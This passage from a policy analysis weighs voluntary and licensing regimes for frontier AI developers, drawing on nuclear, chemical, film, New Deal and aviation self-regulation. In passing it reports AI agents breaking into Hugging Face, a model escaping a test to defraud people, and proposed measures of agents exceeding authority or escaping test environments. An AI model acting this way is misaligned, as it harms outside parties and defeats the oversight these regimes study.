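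Ball argues that negligence law suits this problem badly because intelligence has so many uses that almost any misuse is foreseeable, and because judges and juries without expertise would end up writing the rules. By comparison, we do not hold telephone companies liable for fraud committed over their lines. Competing private bodies could try different methods, including audits done partly by AI, and amend their standards faster than a legislature could.

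A developer's incentive to join depends on how much it fears lawsuits over misuse. If it expects to lose $100 million a year to them and certification costs $30 million, it will join. If courts turn out to be lenient, the protection is worth little and the developer will stay out. The protection also makes it harder for victims to recover their losses. If a fraudster uses a certified model to steal someone's savings, the victim could sue only the fraudster, who may have no money or be impossible to find.

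The reward, protection from misuse claims, is also poorly suited to the dangers of training. Ball accepts that a company should remain liable if its own model escapes from a test and starts defrauding people. The Hugging Face break-in was an accident of this kind, so the protection would not have covered it. A private body could still require controls on training as a condition of certification, but a company that cared mainly about its training schedule could decline to join and keep training.

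#### The guard against lax overseers

Developers who choose their own overseer will be tempted to choose a lenient one. To counter this, Ball proposes that the commission could revoke a negligent private overseer's licence, and all of its clients would then lose their protection at once. Careful companies would therefore avoid overseers with careless clients.

Suppose a lenient body saves a developer $20 million a year, and losing protection would cost it $500 million. The developer should choose a stricter body if it thinks the chance of revocation is more than 4% a year. A chance that high seems achievable if the commission is willing to act.

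But the threat of revoking a licence becomes less credible as a lax body gains clients. The commission can easily shut down a body that certifies one small developer, but if the body certifies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits on the same day, including companies that had done nothing wrong. Developers might therefore feel safest using the same body as the other large developers, which is the opposite of what Ball intends. Ball calls the penalty a blunt instrument and expects it to be used only for serious misconduct for that reason. The commission would also need milder penalties, such as fines on the private body, and the power to recheck some of the body's audits.

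Ball's scheme would be a pseudo-licensing regime with a legal foundation. The government would license the overseers, but a developer that preferred to risk lawsuits could still train and release any model it wanted.

### Does a voluntary regime lead to a law?

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that companies and legislators had been right to begin with disclosure, but that it was now time for binding rules. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so an early law might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real risks. Anthropic had therefore supported transparency laws, including SB 53. By 2026 the Mythos model had shown that the cyber risks were real.

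Amodei proposed compulsory testing of models above a compute threshold by a qualified third party. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a dangerous release. Either an agency or licensed private bodies could run the tests, so Amodei's plan could use Ball's overseers without letting developers opt out. The tests and the blocking power applied only to models headed for release until November, when Amodei extended both to internal training.

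The history of SB 53 supports this account to some extent. The legislature found that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily but that not all of them reported enough, and it then made the practice compulsory. Wildeford describes the same progression in aviation, where airlines' own standards formed the basis of federal rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, since acting too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave people unprotected. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

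The same history also supports the critics, because legislators kept what companies were already doing and dropped much of what went further, such as compulsory outside audits. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but none of the later state bills that CSIS examined includes this. Voluntary practice may therefore speed up the first law while limiting what is in it. Safety frameworks took 28 months to go from Anthropic's first policy to a law in force, and Amodei worried in June that policy was already at least a year behind the technology. Wildeford, who is fairly sympathetic to voluntary commitments, doubts that the usual path from industry practice to regulation can keep up.

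Congress has moved more slowly than the states, and much of its effort has gone into trying to override their laws. In 2025 it considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. President Trump then created a task force to challenge such laws in court. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In exchange, it would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.

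A Senate draft in September was considerably stronger. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that it would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws, and let the government block unsafe models, which would be close to a release licence. Neither draft had become law by early December, so SB 53 remained in force.

The June draft called for disclosure, and the September draft included a blocking power. The Hugging Face break-in became public between the two and seems a likelier cause of the change than voluntary commitments. The voluntary regime may still have helped, because legislators can draft a testing requirement more easily when CAISI and METR have already tested dozens of models. The regime is most likely to delay a law when companies or officials can present it as a reason not to pass one. Signatories could make that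 harder by agreeing now on the statutory text they would support and on a date when their accord expires.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith think this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026), though President Trump could still veto a bill. The six companies' minimum standards under the September accord are due a few weeks after the new members take their seats. Supporters of a law could copy those standards into a bill, while opponents could argue that they make a law unnecessary.

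## What self-regulation achieved in other industries

American nuclear operators, chemical companies and film studios wrote rules for themselves in the twentieth century, partly to keep governments from imposing stricter ones. From 1933 to 1935, the federal government let whole industries write rules that it would then enforce. The results ranged from an inspection system that still exists to a scheme that the Supreme Court struck down within two years.

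| | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Film | Codes of 1933–35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why firms joined | Another accident could close every plant | Public distrust after a disaster | Threats of censorship and boycotts | Relief from price cutting and antitrust law |
| Who checked | Visiting inspectors, many from other utilities | At first, the companies themselves | A central office that read scripts and watched films | Boards run mostly by trade associations |
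| What a breach cost | Embarrassment, higher premiums, a report to the regulator | **Almost nothing** | Exclusion from the best cinemas | Fines and loss of an official emblem |
| What stood behind it in law | Federal reactor licences | Ordinary environmental law | State censorship, but no law requiring the seal | The codes were law |
| How it ended or lasted | Still running | Still running, with outside checks added | Weakened in the 1950s, replaced in 1968 | Struck down in 1935 |

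### Nuclear operators and their inspectors

On 28 March 1979, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Nine months later, the electric utilities that ran America's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. They cooperated because a second accident, even at the worst-run plant, could have turned the public and the government against all of them, which is why Rees's classic account of what followed is titled *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

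INPO's inspections are thorough. Around 2010, when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, INPO inspected each site every two years. A team of about 20 people studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks at the plant, and then took a week or two to write and discuss its report. A third of the team were permanent INPO staff, and another third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months. The rest came from other companies' plants for that inspection only. The team watched the plant's staff handle simulated emergencies and, where possible, real start-ups and shutdowns.

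INPO then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president read every site's grade to the utilities' chief executives in private. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15% got a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, though INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

The industry's mutual insurer also charges well-rated sites lower premiums and expects its customers to belong to INPO. A utility could leave INPO if it arranged equivalent oversight, but the insurer's board would probably discuss cancelling its cover, and no utility had tried by 2010. Federal regulators also expect reactor owners to carry property insurance, so a utility that left INPO could put its licence at risk.

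In the 1980s, INPO put pressure on one of its members, Philadelphia Electric. In December 1984 its inspectors began reporting serious problems at the company's Peach Bottom plant, including employees asleep on the job. Dissatisfied with the company's response, INPO scheduled more inspections and sent further letters. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel that INPO had convened condemned the company's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

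At Peach Bottom, INPO supplied much of the evidence and the peer pressure, but the NRC ordered the shutdown. Stoneturn Consultants' *From Three Mile Island to the Future* (2011) describes roughly this division of work, in which the NRC makes sure that operators meet the conditions of their licences and INPO pushes them towards a higher standard. INPO can be friendly because a utility that ignores it may have to deal with the NRC, which is not. The shutdown came more than two years after the first reports, which is longer than the whole slowdown that Amodei hoped for.

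The nuclear industry's safety record improved greatly. Stoneturn Consultants found that the average radiation dose among plant workers who received any dose had fallen by more than 90% since Three Mile Island. Automatic emergency shutdowns also became much rarer. INPO wasn't responsible for all of this improvement, because the NRC tightened its rules after the accident and utilities could sell more electricity by avoiding unplanned shutdowns.

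Neither body prevented a near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers found that acid had eaten a hole in the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Licensing agencies can also be too lenient. A few months earlier, the NRC had considered ordering the plant to shut down for an inspection, but it let the plant keep running until February 2002.

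INPO matches industry salaries, so it avoids the pay gap that Karpf worried about with embedded evaluators. It can afford to do this because the utilities fund its budget, which was $99 million in 2010, or a little under $1 million per reactor. But this funding doesn't resolve Karpf's other worry, that people who depend on the industry's money can't be independent. The Union of Concerned Scientists has raised that objection to INPO, and has criticised both INPO and the NRC for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough.

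INPO also keeps its grades secret from the public. This probably makes plant managers more candid, and INPO does tell the NRC about serious problems. But without the NRC, outsiders would have no good way to know whether INPO was doing its job.

### Chemical companies without an inspector

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Canadian chemical industry started a safety programme called Responsible Care the following year, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1989. Jennifer Nash found that American trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public or government considered untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking in self-control. The chemical industry was one of these. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, and most people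 did not distinguish between chemical companies.

The chemical companies therefore had much the same motive as the utilities, but they built a far weaker scheme. The association required every member to adopt Responsible Care, which consisted of ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what companies had to organise but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, called for an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could in theory comply by using less paper in its offices.

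Members assessed their own progress each year in a report that the chief executive signed. The association could expel a company for persistently ignoring the codes, but it never did so in the first ten years. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested whether this was enough. It used the federal Toxics Release Inventory, to which factories must report their emissions, to study 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members of the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members tended to be large, so they owned about a third of the facilities.

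A pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another, so comparing total emissions would have been misleading. King and Lenox instead weighted each of 246 chemicals according to the smallest spill the government treats as an emergency. That threshold is one pound for the most toxic chemicals, such as arsenic, and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

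They then estimated how much a factory would normally emit in a given year, based on its size and branch of the industry. A factory's score was positive if it emitted more than this and negative if it emitted less. Each company's score was the average of its factories' scores, weighted by size, and a company counted as improving if its score fell from one year to the next.

Companies that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to join Responsible Care. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members in the models that compared companies with one another. In models that compared each company only with itself over time, membership made no significant difference. Those models are a weak test because they can detect an effect only from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme made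 its members worse, but found no sign that it improved them.

The industry as a whole did cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Progress sped up after the programme began, but only among companies that had not joined. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn public attention to non-members. Alternatively, members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The study measured routine pollution rather than accidents, although an accident had prompted the programme and accidents are the closer parallel to the dangers of frontier AI.

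King and Lenox's main explanation is that membership worked as a "smoke screen". If outsiders can't tell a careful member from a careless one, membership helps both their reputations equally, and either can cite it after a spill as evidence of good intentions. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, describes the problem in insurance terms. The companies with the most to hide have the most reason to join (adverse selection), and they have less reason to make an effort once they are in (moral hazard).

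The September accord could work the same way. No signatory has to publish its audit, so a company with excellent controls and a company with poor ones can both truthfully say they have signed, hired an auditor and set up a board committee.

Criticism eventually led the chemical industry to change its Responsible Care programme. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already described the programme's collective action problems. By 2002, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the association had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders verify. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* cites a federal report that credited King and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. Their research was possible only because a law had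 required every large chemical factory to publish its emissions since 1987, and nobody could do the same study of frontier training runs.

### The Hollywood seal

The film studios ran the private scheme that came closest to a licence. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1915 that films were not protected speech, and several states had boards that could cut or ban them. Hoping to avoid more censorship, the studios' trade association, led by the former postmaster general Will Hays, adopted the Production Code in 1930. The Code restricted sex, crime, profanity and mockery of religion, and banned depictions of romance between black and white people.

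For four years the studios often ignored the Production Code. A studio that disagreed with the association's staff could appeal to a jury of producers from other studios, who knew they might soon want the same favour. Then in 1934 a Catholic campaign, the Legion of Decency, persuaded millions of people to pledge to avoid indecent films. The association responded by creating the Production Code Administration, headed by Joseph Breen. The association's members agreed not to release or show any film without the office's seal, and faced a $25,000 fine if they broke that agreement.

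The rules of Hollywood's Production Code hardly changed in 1934, but compliance improved almost at once. The seal of approval and the threat of a boycott arrived at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. Still, the improvement suggests that the Code's early failure had little to do with the content of its rules. The Code had lacked an office that could refuse permission and a way to enforce its refusals.

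The refusal mattered because it kept a film out of the major studios' cinemas. In 1945 the five largest studios had interests in only about 17% of American cinemas, but these included at least 70% of the first-run cinemas in cities with more than 100,000 people. A film without a seal could still play in small independent cinemas, but earning back its cost there would be hard. When the association moved to withdraw the seal from *The Outlaw* in 1946, Howard Hughes went to court and argued that the arrangement violated antitrust law, but the judge declined to intervene.

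Breen's office read scripts before filming and watched finished films before release. These reviews resembled the two permissions that a full licensing system for AI would require, one for training and one for release. The office's job was much easier, though, because a film is far more predictable from its script than a model is from its training plan.

The Supreme Court undermined the arrangement in *United States v. Paramount Pictures* (1948). The case was about the studios' control over distributing and showing films, not about the Code, but it forced the large studios to separate from their cinema chains. Cinema owners could then book whatever films drew audiences. In 1952 the Court also extended free-speech protection to films, which weakened the threat of state censorship.

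A year later United Artists released *The Moon Is Blue*, a mild comedy about seduction, without a seal, and it made a good profit, which other distributors noticed. The studios relaxed the Code in 1956 and again in 1966, and replaced it with age ratings in 1968. Television and foreign films had also changed what audiences expected, so the 1948 ruling was not the only cause. But the Code had depended on the studios' power over cinemas, the same power that violated antitrust law.

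The case also shows that self-regulation can be effective without being good. Breen could keep a film out of the main cinemas without explaining the decision to any court or elected official. His office enforced the ban on interracial romance along with its other rules. Since the public had no say in the rules, the studios could satisfy the groups that threatened them most and ignore other people's interests.

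### Industry codes with the force of law

Under the National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933, a trade association could write a "code of fair competition" for its industry and submit it to President Roosevelt. Once he approved the code, it became law for every company in the industry, including those that had opposed it. Neither INPO nor the studios ever had this power. The Act also exempted the codes from antitrust law and let courts fine offenders up to $500 for each day of a violation.

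Most industries were eager to take part. Prices had collapsed in the Depression, and companies wanted to stop undercutting one another. They also knew that the President could write a code for an industry that failed to produce one. The government approved more than 500 codes in less than two years. Companies that cooperated could display a blue eagle, and officials urged the public to shop only where they saw one.

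Some of the codes restricted production. The first code, for cotton textiles, allowed mills to run their machines for no more than two 40-hour shifts a week. This limit on machine time was similar to a limit on compute and had the same weakness, since a mill with better machines could make more cloth in the same hours. The Act also let the President require every business in a troubled industry to get a licence. Roosevelt never used that power, and it lapsed after a year.

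The codes were hard to enforce. Each industry's trade association usually dominated the code authority that oversaw compliance. By 1934 many small companies were ignoring the minimum prices and wages, and the Justice Department hesitated to prosecute because it was unsure the Act was constitutional. A review board led by the lawyer Clarence Darrow reported that large companies had used many of the codes against smaller ones. Many economists think the codes slowed the recovery by keeping prices high.

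The test case involved four brothers named Schechter, who ran poultry slaughterhouses in Brooklyn and had been convicted of breaking the local poultry code, partly by letting customers choose individual chickens from a coop. In *Schechter Poultry v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the convictions and struck down the code system, about three weeks before the National Industrial Recovery Act was due to expire. It held that Congress had given the President almost unlimited freedom to turn an industry's proposals into law, and that the brothers' business was too local for Congress to regulate in this way.

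The second of these grounds would hardly help an AI company, since frontier developers sell to the whole world and later courts have read Congress's power over commerce much more broadly. The first still matters, because if Congress wanted the AI companies' own safety standards to bind outsiders, it would have to say what the standards are for and give a public body real control over them. An agreement that binds only its signatories does not raise this problem, because everyone bound by it has consented.

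### What airlines share with one another

Aviation is a more encouraging example, though its arrangement is less ambitious than a licence. In the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, airlines, manufacturers and the Federal Aviation Administration study accident data, agree on safety improvements, and rely on airlines' commitments to carry them out. The Flight Safety Foundation credits the team with cutting the risk of death on US commercial flights by 83% between 1998 and 2008, although better aircraft and ordinary regulation must also have contributed.

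The airlines went on to share recorded flight data and confidential reports from their staff. They can do so safely because no party may use the shared data to measure an individual contributor's performance or safety, a promise described in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. An airline can therefore report a string of bad landings without fearing that the report will count against it.

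Gizmodo's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* proposes a similar team for AI companies, whose safety efforts it describes as separate and mostly reactive. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes most of the leading developers, acknowledges that frontier AI is still at an early stage in building channels for sharing safety information. Such sharing would be valuable and would not require any company to slow down.

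It would also be useless for enforcing a pause, because reports that can't count against a company can't trigger a hold on its training or prove that it broke an agreement. Letting them count would give the company a reason to report less. Signatories would do better to create two separate bodies, one that collects incident reports in confidence and another that inspects companies and judges whether they complied.

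Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power. They conclude that voluntary initiatives can play an important part in governing frontier AI because they use the companies' own expertise and resources. They address recommendations to national regulators as well as industry groups, which makes sense because the voluntary schemes in both industries supplemented a licensing system and never had to replace one. A US airline can't fly without a federal certificate, and a utility can't run a reactor without a licence.

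### Do frontier developers meet the same conditions?

According to Tuck School of Business, King says the more effective programmes have three things in common: they rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline members, they evaluate compliance clearly and impartially, and they give members a forum for changing the rules. The four cases suggest some further conditions. The table's ratings for AI are a judgement about the leading American developers at the end of 2026.

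| Condition | Where it helped | Does it hold for frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Few firms | Nuclear power, film | **Yes** |
| A reputation that all firms share | Nuclear power | Partly |
| Control over something that every firm needs | Film (cinemas), nuclear power (insurance) | Possibly, through chips and cloud computing |
| A regulator that can shut a member down | Nuclear power | **No**, only improvised powers |
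| Settled ways to measure safety | Nuclear power | **No** |
| No lasting prize for breaking ranks | Nuclear power | **No** |

Six companies signed the September accord, compared with 26 nuclear utilities in 2010 and 130 or more chemical companies in Responsible Care. In a group of six, each company can see that its own conduct matters, and the chief executives can all meet in one room, as those of INPO's members do.

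Frontier AI developers share a reputation among legislators more than among customers. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, legislators considered rules for every frontier developer, so one company's accident can lead to restrictions on the others. But a customer who loses confidence in OpenAI can switch to Anthropic, whereas a household in 1979 could not choose a different electric utility. A developer with a better reputation for safety may even gain from a rival's accident.

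A shared reputation can also lead companies to work on their image instead of the underlying problem. King and Lenox point out that the chemical companies were protecting their public image rather than clean air and water, and a trade association can improve an image without reducing pollution. This is harder when outsiders can measure the results.

#### Measuring safety

INPO's inspectors visit plants built to a small number of reactor designs, and engineers have understood the physics of those designs for decades. The inspectors can count unplanned shutdowns and measure radiation doses, and a plant will be much the same when they return two years later. By contrast, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment" for AI. Models soon reach the top score on any given test, testers often don't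 report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate may become inaccurate once the developer changes the system.

Nguyen and colleagues would certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a particular model on a particular day. This is sensible and resembles what INPO does. But Responsible Care also set standards for processes rather than results, and a company could meet them without polluting any less. An AI scheme would need at least some measures of outcomes, such as how often agents exceed their authority or get out of a test environment, and a body outside the company would need to do the counting.

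#### The missing regulator

In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began supervising the largest investment banks through a voluntary programme instead of regulation. The banks could leave at any time and assess much of their own risk. One of them, Bear Stearns, collapsed in March 2008. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme that September and said that "voluntary regulation does not work".

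The other scheme concerned coal ash, the toxic waste from power stations. Electric utilities offered a voluntary plan for managing it, and the Environmental Protection Agency held back from regulating. In December 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash and water. The agency did not issue national rules until 2015.

The government has some power over AI companies, as the Fable shutdown showed, so an industry inspector could threaten to report a company to the government. But INPO's members know what the NRC requires and what it can do to them, whereas AI companies have to guess. A vague threat makes companies careful to stay on good terms with the administration, but it may not make them more careful about safety.

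In July 2026 Hassabis proposed filling the gap with a Frontier AI Standards Body. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, the body would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but would later be required to deploy a model in the United States. Three days after Hassabis published the idea, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal.

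Lawfare notes that the Frontier Model Forum already provides part of the machinery for such a body. It lacks statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight, which are most of what makes FINRA a regulator. A broker who deals with the public generally has to belong to FINRA, which can fine its members and expel them from the business.

Even FINRA has faced a version of the *Schechter* problem. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped it from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body probably can't make the final decision on who may stay in business. An AI standards body with the power to block a model would need a public agency that could review its decisions quickly. The government would still have to build a competent regulator, although that regulator could be smaller than one that did all the testing itself.

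One risk in the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan is that a company could quietly withdraw its funding or evaluators' access to its models. Nguyen and colleagues point out that evaluators now get access at each company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time. To prevent withdrawal, they propose multi-year agreements that tie access to funding and include models a company uses only internally. They would also keep AI companies' money out of the writing of safety standards and let it pay for shared testing tools instead. By contrast, utilities pay for everything INPO does, but they also answer to the NRC.

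The oil industry's experience shows that companies can copy INPO's form without its independence. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, a national commission urged the industry to create a safety body with no role in lobbying. The industry's main lobby group, the American Petroleum Institute, set up the Center for Offshore Safety under its own control. The National Academies' *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* later recommended making the centre independent and requiring every company working offshore to join.

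#### The prize for moving first

Nuclear utilities rarely competed with one another when they founded INPO. Most had a regional monopoly and charged prices that a state commission approved, so a utility could not win its neighbour's customers by neglecting safety. Utilities could also lend each other inspectors without revealing much commercially valuable information. AI companies could not do the same, because an OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inspecting Anthropic's training would learn things worth a great deal of money.

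Airlines compete but still cooperate on safety. An airline gains nothing lasting from keeping quiet about a faulty sensor, and all airlines lose passengers after a crash. AI companies are in a similar position when they share reports of jailbreaks or attempted break-ins. A pause is different because it stops the activity that wins customers.

Under the Production Code, even a small gain was enough to tempt film companies to break the rules. United Artists gained only one film's profits by releasing *The Moon Is Blue* without the Code's seal, and any rival could make a similar film the following year. Others still followed once the studios could no longer keep such films out of the best cinemas. An AI developer that broke a pause could gain far more, and its rivals might not get the chance to catch up.
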